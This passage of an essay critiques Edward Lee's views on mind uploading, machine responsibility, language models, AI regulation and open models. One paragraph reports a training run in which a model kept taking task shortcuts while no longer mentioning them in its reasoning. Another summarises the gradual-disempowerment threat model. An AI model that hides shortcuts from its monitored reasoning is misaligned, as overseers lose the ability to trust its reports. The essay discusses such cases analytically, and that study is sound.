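where C is the greatest number of bits per second that the channel can carry reliably, B is its bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A channel with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 can carry 3,000 × log2(1,001), or about 29,900 bits per second. In an hour that comes to roughly 13 megabytes, however much detail there is at the other end. Reducing the noise raises the limit, but only a channel with no noise at all would have no limit.

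Any scan of a brain is such a channel, so it can deliver only a finite number of bits. The copy will be complete only if a finite number of bits can represent the mind. Lee accepts that his mind is information but sees no valid reason to assume the information is digital. A continuous quantity can take infinitely many values between any two others, and most of them have no finite digital description.

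He then argues that no experiment could settle the matter. Every measurement is also a noisy channel that returns a finite number of bits, so its results would look the same whether or not the mind contained something more. He told Mason that if a company sold uploads, no one, "outside of you, perhaps", could know whether one had worked.

This argument is sound for the claim that a mind consists of some finite number of bits, however large, but it does not apply to claims that name a number. The claim that a person's memory holds no more than a million bits, for example, would be disproved if that person reliably recalled two million. Physicists similarly dispute whether the universe is digital. McCabe (2004), in *Universe creation on a computer*, argues that the hypothesis of a universe running on a digital computer makes testable predictions. Backreaction's *No, we probably don’t live in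 a computer* (2017) reports that researchers have looked for violations of special relativity that a universe made of discrete pieces might produce, and found none. Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, is closer to Lee and faults the simulation hypothesis for being unfalsifiable, not for being false. A particular grid of space and time may be testable even if the general idea of a digital universe is not.

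If no experiment can show that a mind is finite digital information, then no experiment can show that it isn't, either. Lee also prefers continuous models because he thinks they are often simpler. Simplicity is a reason to choose a model of physics, but it gives a customer little basis for judging whether an upload would work.

### What a copy could be missing

Noise creates a further difficulty for Lee, because it limits observers as well as scanners. If a copy reproduced a brain down to the level at which noise hides finer detail, friends, doctors and instruments could not reliably detect what was missing, because they too would observe the copy through noisy channels. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene makes a related point about digital audio. A recording is not infinitely precise, but it captures what listeners care about, and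 he assumes that a satisfactory copy of a brain would do the same.

Lee could answer that the owner of the mind might notice, even if nobody else did. But the parts of a brain also communicate through noisy signals. If one group of neurons cannot reliably pass a very fine detail to another, it is hard to see how that detail could do much for memory or reasoning. This also makes gradual uploading more plausible, since an artificial neuron would only have to match the old neuron's signals to within the noise.

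Lee has used this reasoning himself, about DNA. In *Are Real Numbers Real?* (2017), a post on the website for his book *Plato and the Nerd* (2017), he writes that reproduction is a noisy channel from one generation to the next, so a richer code would be pointless and DNA "might as well be encoded digitally". He does not apply the same test to signals within the brain. He suggests that the mind may rely on a continuum, which would explain why children do not inherit their parents' minds. A simpler explanation is that people do not write their memories into their eggs and sperm, which would be true whether or not memories were digital.

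Lee's argument is stronger when he rejects what he calls the DNA fallacy, the idea that a person must be digital because DNA is. He puts human DNA at about two gigabytes, far less than a laptop holds, and points out that DNA does not build anything by itself. To recreate a woolly mammoth, biologists would have to put mammoth DNA into an elephant's cell and the cell into an elephant's womb, and the cell and womb both contribute information. This shows that DNA is not a complete description of an animal, but not that a complete description would have to be infinite.

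The noise objection does not address whether an uploaded copy that behaves exactly like the original would be the same person, or whether it would be conscious. But Shannon's theorem, which Lee's argument was supposed to add to the debate, has no bearing on either question.

### Blame, causes and the first-person self

Lee also thinks one important fact about machines will remain unknowable. In his May 2020 introduction to *The Coevolution*, he asked whether people would ever have to hold self-driving cars accountable for their actions. He told Mason that the question was becoming practical, because machines that act independently can cause damage for which no human is clearly to blame.

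Lee argues that people hold an agent responsible only if it can reason about causes, for example by judging that one action will lead to an accident and another will not. He says nobody can reason about causes objectively, so an agent needs a first-person self to do it. Nobody could ever be certain that a machine had such a self, he argues, so nobody could be certain whether it deserved blame.

Lee's argument is weakest where it moves from causal reasoning to a self. *Observation and Interaction* (Lee, 2019) bases this step on the finding that observation alone cannot establish causes. Suppose women are more likely than men to take a certain drug and also more likely to recover without it. The drug will then look effective even if it does nothing. The best remedy is to decide at random who gets the drug, which requires intervening instead of only observing. Lee calls this kind of involvement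 first-person and subjective.

Software can interfere with the world too. Lee's own example from 2022 is Facebook, which shows a new design to randomly chosen users and compares their clicks with those of everyone else. He writes that a company could automate this so that software would "experiment and learn what causes users to click on ads". Such a program would reason about causes in the sense relevant to the argument, yet hardly anyone would credit it with a self. "First-person" can mean taking part in events, which a program can do, or having an inner point of view, which is much harder to establish. The argument supports only the first meaning, but its conclusion depends on the second.

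Lee's own remarks about the self make the step harder to defend. He told Mason that consciousness comes in degrees, and that worms with a couple of hundred neurons can tell whether they are moving or something is moving beneath them. He added that a lot of software already has this ability to distinguish itself from its surroundings. If selves come in degrees, responsibility may too, and people would not need a yes-or-no answer about the machine.

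The demand for certainty is also too strict. In the 2022 paper Lee describes two imaginary entities, one that could have free will and one that could not. Passive observers cannot tell them apart, but someone who interacts with them repeatedly can become as confident as they like about which is which, short of certainty. The result applies to a tiny mathematical universe and does not provide a practical test for a self, but it shows that very strong evidence can be possible even when the answer is "never for sure". Courts already convict people without being certain about their inner lives.

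Elsewhere in the interview, Lee makes a point about credit that offers a better way to think about blame. Three French artists called Obvious sold an AI-generated portrait at Christie's for about $430,000. They had made it largely with software written by a teenager, who had used a technique invented by the researcher Ian Goodfellow. Lee thought it was a mistake to look for a single creator. By the same reasoning, when a machine causes harm and there is no single culprit, its designers, owners and users may still share the blame.

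Mason asked what this meant for machine rights, if selves are so hard to identify. Lee replied that rights would be a cultural decision, made as part of a society's system of justice. He thought people were "a long way off" from wanting to give rights to machines and might never do so, because humans control who gets rights and may reserve them for their own species, though he noted that people already give some rights to animals. Lee was predicting what societies will decide without addressing what they should decide. That leaves open what people would owe a machine that might have a self, which is a pressing question if, as he believes, nobody can ever rule one out.

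### What changed after large language models

Lee had begun to describe AI differently before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *Limits of Machines, Limits of Humans*, the slides for his May lecture in Vienna, Lee (2022) suggests that today's neural networks may be "brute-force algorithmic simulations of non-algorithmic processes". His evidence is reservoir computing, in which engineers replace the middle layers of a neural network with a fixed physical system. An input disturbs the system, and engineers train a simple layer to interpret the disturbance. Researchers have used buckets of water, bundles of carbon nanotubes and living cells as reservoirs. As Aichinger-Fankhauser reports, Lee also raised the conjecture that the human brain could be a reservoir.

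Reservoir computing supports Lee's claim that information processing need not consist of algorithms. But if water, cells and digital chips can all do the same job, the material matters less than he suggested when he wrote that machines would never resemble people because they were made of the wrong stuff. The example of the buckets of water fits Putnam's view better, since he held that different materials can support the same mental processes.

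Lee then found a much more impressive example in large language models. In the 2023 interview by Lee and Steffen, he marvelled that the ability to reason logically and think about numbers had emerged from predicting the next token. This suggested to him that the human brain "may be fundamentally a prediction engine" and that logic might be just a mechanism for improving its predictions. He also said that some AIs already exceed human capabilities, since nobody can match ChatGPT's breadth of knowledge. He did not see this as a complete break, because every useful tool exceeds human abilities in some way.

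In *Rational Machines?*, his slides from November 2023, Lee compares the mistakes of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 to those of a four-year-old, a fifteen-year-old and a graduate student. In one example, a rabbit population multiplies by *a* each year and then loses *b* rabbits, so that *x* rabbits become 27*x* − 26 after three years. The task is to find *a* and *b*, which are 3 and 2. With a hint, GPT-4 restated the puzzle as a function applied three times, f(f(f(*x*))) = 27*x* − 26, where f(*x*) = *ax* − *b*. The model was predicting tokens, and Lee stresses that it did not use a program for symbolic algebra or rely on the computer's arithmetic hardware for its concept of numbers.

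Critics had called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning they recombine text without understanding it. SciLogs' *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* reports a talk by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, who thinks people should have abandoned this view when GPT-4 arrived, because such models can go far beyond their training data. That supports Lee's admiration for the models but not his conclusion about the brain, because two systems can produce similar results in different ways. Gresham College (2026) calls the resemblance between predictive theories of the brain and generative AI superficial, and emphasises that the real world constantly corrects the brain's predictions. Lee had discussed similar theories in his 2022 paper, so the idea of a predictive brain was not entirely a reaction to ChatGPT.

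Lee's new position is partly consistent with his old one, since he had always said that human thought is mostly not step-by-step reasoning and he now says the same of AI. But his conclusion about machines has changed. In 2020 he argued that computers might be unable to replicate human thought because they work algorithmically. By 2023 he was calling the computers' algorithmic operations "incidental" to what language models can do. If they are incidental, they are no longer a reason to expect a permanent gap between computers and people. His argument that nobody could verify an upload is unaffected. The main difference he still sees between AI and human thought is AI's lack of a body, and he raises this tentatively on a slide that reads, "Perhaps this is the fundamental difference?"

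### Robots and self-driving cars

Later events can test Lee's argument about the importance of bodies more directly than the rest of his case. In 2020 he told Mason that robots folded towels very slowly and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that self-driving cars seemed to have stalled. The remark about cars was soon out of date. Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix that October, and by 2025 it operated in several American cities. Lee's broader point, that driving had proved much harder than many people predicted, has held up better.

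Lee changed his forecast for robots after language models appeared. He told Steffen that AI's lack of a body would change "rather quickly" and that robots would probably become extremely good at handling objects, which he found scary and exciting. A year later, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry under the control of a neural network. The network had first learned from images and text, without a body, and this helped it control the robot.

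Lee also said in 2020 that human-level AI would require machines to interact with the physical world far more than they did then. But in July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems without having bodies. Lee could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and that mathematics is only one part of human intelligence. Driverless taxis and laundry-folding robots do interact with the physical world, but digital computers control them too, so they do not support his prediction that such contact would make machines less digital.

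## What people can steer: regulation, explanations, licensing and open models

In Lee's evolutionary view, people can influence technology but not control it. He told Luke Robert Mason in the 2020 interview for the FUTURES Podcast that no one knows how to control an evolutionary process, but that people who understand how it works can "nudge" it. In his 2022 summer school slides, Lee asks "Are we in control?" The "we" could be all eight billion people, or only the engineers, business leaders or users, and "control" could mean designing the systems, choosing whether to use them or being able to pull the plug. People depend too heavily on computers to pull the plug. Users have some say, though the products also change them. Lee lists three familiar remedies under the heading "meagre mitigations": keeping humans in the loop, teaching ethics to engineers and regulating technology.

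### The social media loop

Lee's main example of a process that people could nudge is addictive social media. A product that hooks its users spreads further than its rivals, so it survives. Developers then build the next version from it, and that version hooks people more effectively. Lee told Mason that because nobody has to intend this, lawmakers who blame addiction on a deliberate choice by engineers or Silicon Valley executives will write ineffective rules. For the same reason, he doubted that ethics training for engineers would help. If one company's engineers refuse to make a product addictive, he said, its users will drift to a company whose engineers are less scrupulous.

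A loop has no fixed starting point, so people can intervene anywhere in it. Lee proposed teaching users through serious school courses on the cultural context of technology, and said he didn't think anyone had tried this. Finland and other countries had taught media literacy for years, though Lee had something broader in mind. A bigger difficulty with his proposal is that knowing a product is addictive does not free people from it. Most smokers know the risks, and smoking declined most where governments added taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws to health education.

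Measures like these work without good intentions because they change which products are profitable. Lee's theory therefore supports regulation more strongly than his word "meagre" suggests. It counts against rules that try to police motives, but a rule that makes addictive design unprofitable changes which designs are selected. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, instead removes some users from the feedback loop. Ethics training may also do more than Lee allows. Engineers are a source of mutations in his theory, and someone has to introduce a better default setting before selection can favour it.

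The slides add a second loop. Advertisers pay for clicks, so companies profit from software that predicts what people will click on. Lee writes that political extremists are more predictable than moderates, and that the software improves its accuracy by making people more predictable. He expects people to end up on "islands of disjoint truths".

The evidence supports the first loop better than the second. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, as Lee's account of addiction would predict, but their political attitudes did not become measurably less polarised. Three months may be too short to undo the effect of years of use, so the result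 weakens Lee's claim about extremism without refuting it.

### Explanations and the parole judges

One popular way to regulate AI is to require explanations of its decisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and many lawyers find a similar right in the EU's older data protection law. Lee thinks enforcing such a right would be a mistake. He gave his reasons in his Vienna lecture of May 2022, which Aichinger-Fankhauser reports.

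A neural network reaches a decision through an enormous number of additions and multiplications. An engineer could list them all, but the list would not help a rejected loan applicant judge whether the decision was fair. Lee compared such a list to an explanation of the war in Ukraine in terms of interacting electrons and protons. *Certainty or Intelligence* (Lee, 2024), the slides for a later talk, defines an explanation as a short algorithm whose rules people have agreed on. It has to be short because people can follow only a few steps of reasoning, a limit that the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality.

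Some useful explanations do not retrace a machine's steps. For example, a bank could tell a loan applicant that an income 5,000 euros higher would have changed the decision. Anyone with access to the system can check this by changing the income and running the system again, which nobody can do with a human loan officer. Lee is right that the arithmetic behind a machine's decision does not explain it, but the decision may still be explainable in other ways.

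Lee also argued that people are no better at explaining themselves, because they often decide by intuition and find the reasons afterwards. His evidence was a study of Israeli parole hearings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days over ten months. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and nearly none by the end. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for the gravity of the crime, time served and previous imprisonment. They suspected that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to leave things as they are. Lee said that any of these judges could have given a rational explanation for a ruling, but would not have mentioned lunch.

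The study has serious critics. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last in a session. Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2. He simulated a judge who never gets tired but avoids starting a case that would run past the break. Long cases, and therefore favourable rulings, then become rare at the end of a session.

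In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, examined 804 new rulings from the same parole system. The share of prisoners released fell from 60 per cent to around 30 per cent over a session. They report that lawyers do not account for the fall, and they found little evidence that planning was the main cause. Case order therefore plausibly has an effect, about half the size of the original, but the cause is still uncertain.

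The cause matters for Lee's argument because the judges' written reasons left out something important if fatigue moved them, but may have been entirely accurate if they only put off the long cases. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that is a better example for Lee. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Most did not notice, and many then justified their choice by citing features of the face they had rejected.

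Lee expects machines to become even better than people at rationalising decisions. In the abstract of his talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, he predicts that a demand for explanations will lead engineers to build AIs that can justify any decision, using more precedents than a human could. That would make the decisions harder for people to contest and give the machines more power. He later tested this with a visiting scholar, Moez Ben Haj Hmida. *Certainty vs. Intelligence* (Lee, 2024), the conference paper that followed the 2024 talk, reports that they gave ChatGPT legal cases and asked it to justify various possible decisions. It usually produced a convincing case for any of them. The test shows that a persuasive justification is poor evidence of how anyone reached a decision, but not that ChatGPT misreports its own decisions, since a good barrister can also argue convincingly for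 any outcome.

More direct evidence comes from a training accident that Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts on tasks also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but this did not mean the model took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

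This is close to what Lee feared, because pressure on the stated reasons made them a worse guide to the behaviour. But the 11.2 per cent figure also counts against him, because it means the written reasoning had originally revealed most of the shortcuts. A model's account of itself can be informative as long as nobody trains the model to make that account look good. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Lee's prediction therefore applies best to explanations that a company must produce to satisfy a regulator, since the company has an incentive to train its models to make those look good.

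### Licensing machines on their record

In Vienna, Lee suggested that people license machines instead of demanding explanations from them. Employers give people more responsibility as they gain experience, and he would let a machine advance in its "career" the same way. A licence would depend on how well the system performs, so nobody would have to understand why it made each decision.

The amount of testing this approach requires depends on how rare the failures must be. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in *N* decisions, a tester needs about 3*N* decisions in a row without a failure. That is 3,000 decisions for a failure rate of one in a thousand, but 300 million for one in a hundred million. The test cases must also resemble the ones the system will handle later, and the system must stay the same. A doctor's record is a good guide to next year's work because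 it will be the same doctor. An AI company may replace its model several times in a year, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one's performance.

California already licenses driverless cars. In October 2023, a separate accident threw a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi braked hard but then moved out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled all its driverless vehicles. Lee discusses the case in his 2024 paper and sees the recall as an advantage over human drivers, because the experience of one car can improve the whole fleet. But the whole fleet also shares any flaw. A licence based on a system's record also depends on that record being accurate, and the company that wants the licence usually keeps the record. Cruise later admitted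 to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

### Certainty or intelligence

Licensing a machine means accepting that it will sometimes fail. In an April 2024 online lecture, "Certainty or Intelligence: Pick One!", Lee argued that engineers must accept this. They want proof that an autonomous system will behave safely, but they also want it to adapt to situations it has never encountered, and Lee calls these goals contradictory.

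His first argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a statement *S* after an observation *O*:

p(S | O) = p(O | S) p(S) / p(O)

Here p(S) is the prior, the probability of *S* before the observation, and p(O | S) is the probability of the observation if *S* is true. Let *S* be "the car will stay in its lane". If the prior is 1, then p(O | S) equals p(O), the two cancel, and the result is 1 whatever the car does. A prior of 0 also stays at 0. In the paper, Lee imagines engineers who have proved that no pedestrian could fit under the car. The probability that somebody is there would then be set to 0, and no sensor reading could raise it.

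A slightly lower prior gives a very different result. If the prior is 0.99 and the car does something 100 times more likely when *S* is false than when it is true, the odds in favour of *S* drop from 99 to 1 to 0.99 to 1, and its probability falls to about 0.50. A second, independent observation of the same kind reduces it to about 0.01.

The mathematics is correct, but it only rules out a certainty that engineers seldom need. Aviation regulators, for example, want catastrophic failures limited to about one per billion flight hours. Strong enough evidence can still overturn a prior that close to certainty. A system that is certain about one statement can also still learn about others. A car with a mechanical limiter that keeps it below 30 kilometres an hour can still learn to recognise pedestrians. Lee himself calls this argument trivial and asks on a slide whether Bayes' rule is the real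 reason for the conflict.

Second, Lee argues that engineers can prove things only about models, which he divides into two kinds. An engineering model, such as a computer program, describes what a machine should do, and the manufacturer makes the machine match it. Chips match such models extremely reliably. A scientific model has to match something that already exists, such as a city street. Nobody can make a street conform to a model, so a proof about a self-driving car is only as good as its assumptions about the street. The methods for such proofs also work only for very small neural networks, far smaller than modern AIs.

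He then argues, more speculatively, that if logic and mathematics are products of intelligence and not its foundation, the procedures that give certainty cannot account for intelligence. This builds on his view that the reasoning of language models emerged from prediction. Even if he is right, a result can be certain however someone found it. Mathematicians often guess a theorem by intuition and prove it later, and a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. The practical half of his argument is much stronger, because no comparable check exists for a claim about everything that might happen on a street.

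Lee's suggestions are less stark than his title. Engineers could treat an AI as a noisy sensor, which they already know how to handle, and let conventional software make the decision. They could also restrict what the AI is able to do, as flight software prevents a pilot from putting an airliner into a dangerous position. Both approaches give engineers firm guarantees about part of a system and leave the rest free to adapt. They work best when someone can say in advance which actions are dangerous, which is easier for an aircraft's angle than for a chatbot's advice.

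### Regulation and open models

When Barbara Steffen asked in 2023 how to ensure the ethical use of AI, Lee doubted that any measure could guarantee it. He still told her, as Lee and Steffen record, that any powerful technology, including AI, needs "societal control and regulation". He said that nobody yet knew how to regulate AI and that even defining the terms a law would need was hard. When Steffen suggested that regulation always lags behind technology, he had no definitive answer because he was neither a lawyer nor a policy expert. He saw his role as helping those experts understand the machines. He had also discussed the regulatory side of coevolution on Singularity Radio that June.

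This is more favourable to regulation than the previous year's slides. The European Union has since written a legal definition of an AI system into the AI Act, so the problem of defining terms could be solved, though a workable definition does not make a law effective. A guarantee is also the wrong standard, since few people would abolish speed limits for failing to guarantee safe driving.

Lee was more definite about open models. He told Steffen that he was "very much in favor" of making large language models open source, despite the risks. He said open models would allow bad uses, but also good ones that no company could profit from. He also argued that keeping the mechanisms hidden was "probably a fool's errand", because people have little control over the direction of technology.

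On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

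The resold access supports Lee's argument, because it shows that criminals can also reach models that a company tries to control. But a company can close an account when it discovers abuse, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lee's hope that people will suppress harmful software depends on being able to withdraw it. Even a few months of secrecy could also give defenders time to repair their systems. Openness may still be the better policy for most models, and the agency's remark about security practice suggests that careful defenders can cope with the attacks seen so far. But the case for openness has to depend on how dangerous a particular model is, which Lee's general argument about control does not address.

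### Gradual disempowerment and digital humanism

Lee's modest hopes for steering assume that people will keep enough influence to keep nudging. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people might lose that influence without any machine seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists. As AI takes over more of this work, the incentive to serve people weakens. Each step can make sense to the company or government that takes it. These losses of influence also reinforce one another, for instance when businesses that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

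Lee came close to this idea in May 2020, when he wrote in his introduction to *The Coevolution* that a gradual coevolution in which people change along with machines is "no less scary" than the takeovers of science fiction. But he expects people to recognise harms as illnesses and treat them, and gradual disempowerment may never look like an illness. If machines already shape what users want and believe, as he suggests in his own slides, the users who are supposed to notice the harm are also not independent judges of it.

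Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from people being unnecessary to people being powerless. Pensioners, for example, have considerable political influence in most democracies although they do not work. But that influence depends on votes, property rights and institutions in which other people still work and can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people retain, limiting the role of AI in some decisions and strengthening democratic institutions. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Lee thinks people have always had less control than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but he is more optimistic that people will keep what they have.

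Lee's answer to who should do the steering is digital humanism, a term he credits to Hannes Werthner, a former dean of informatics at TU Wien who organised a series of workshops on it. Lee suggested to Werthner that the movement could resemble the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who reshaped the philosophy of science in the early twentieth century. He told Mason that technologists need to "grow up" and that a new philosophy of technology would have to draw on economics, politics, psychology and biology. As a practical reason, he told Steffen that he hears thoughtful proposals from other fields at conferences and can tell at once that they will fail because AIs do not work that way. He assumes that his own ideas about society sound just as naive to the experts.

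He also told Steffen that he would like to replace "AI" with "IA", for intelligence augmentation, meaning machines that improve people's own abilities. In one of his examples, AIs expose the human prejudices they learn from their training data, so people could study the machines to understand and perhaps correct their own culture.

The movement's founding manifesto, published in Vienna in 2019, calls on people to shape technologies according to human values and needs instead of allowing technologies to shape humans. If Lee is right about coevolution, the second half of that demand is impossible, because tools have shaped people since the invention of writing. He can still support the first half, but then he needs a way to decide which human values should count when the machines are changing them.
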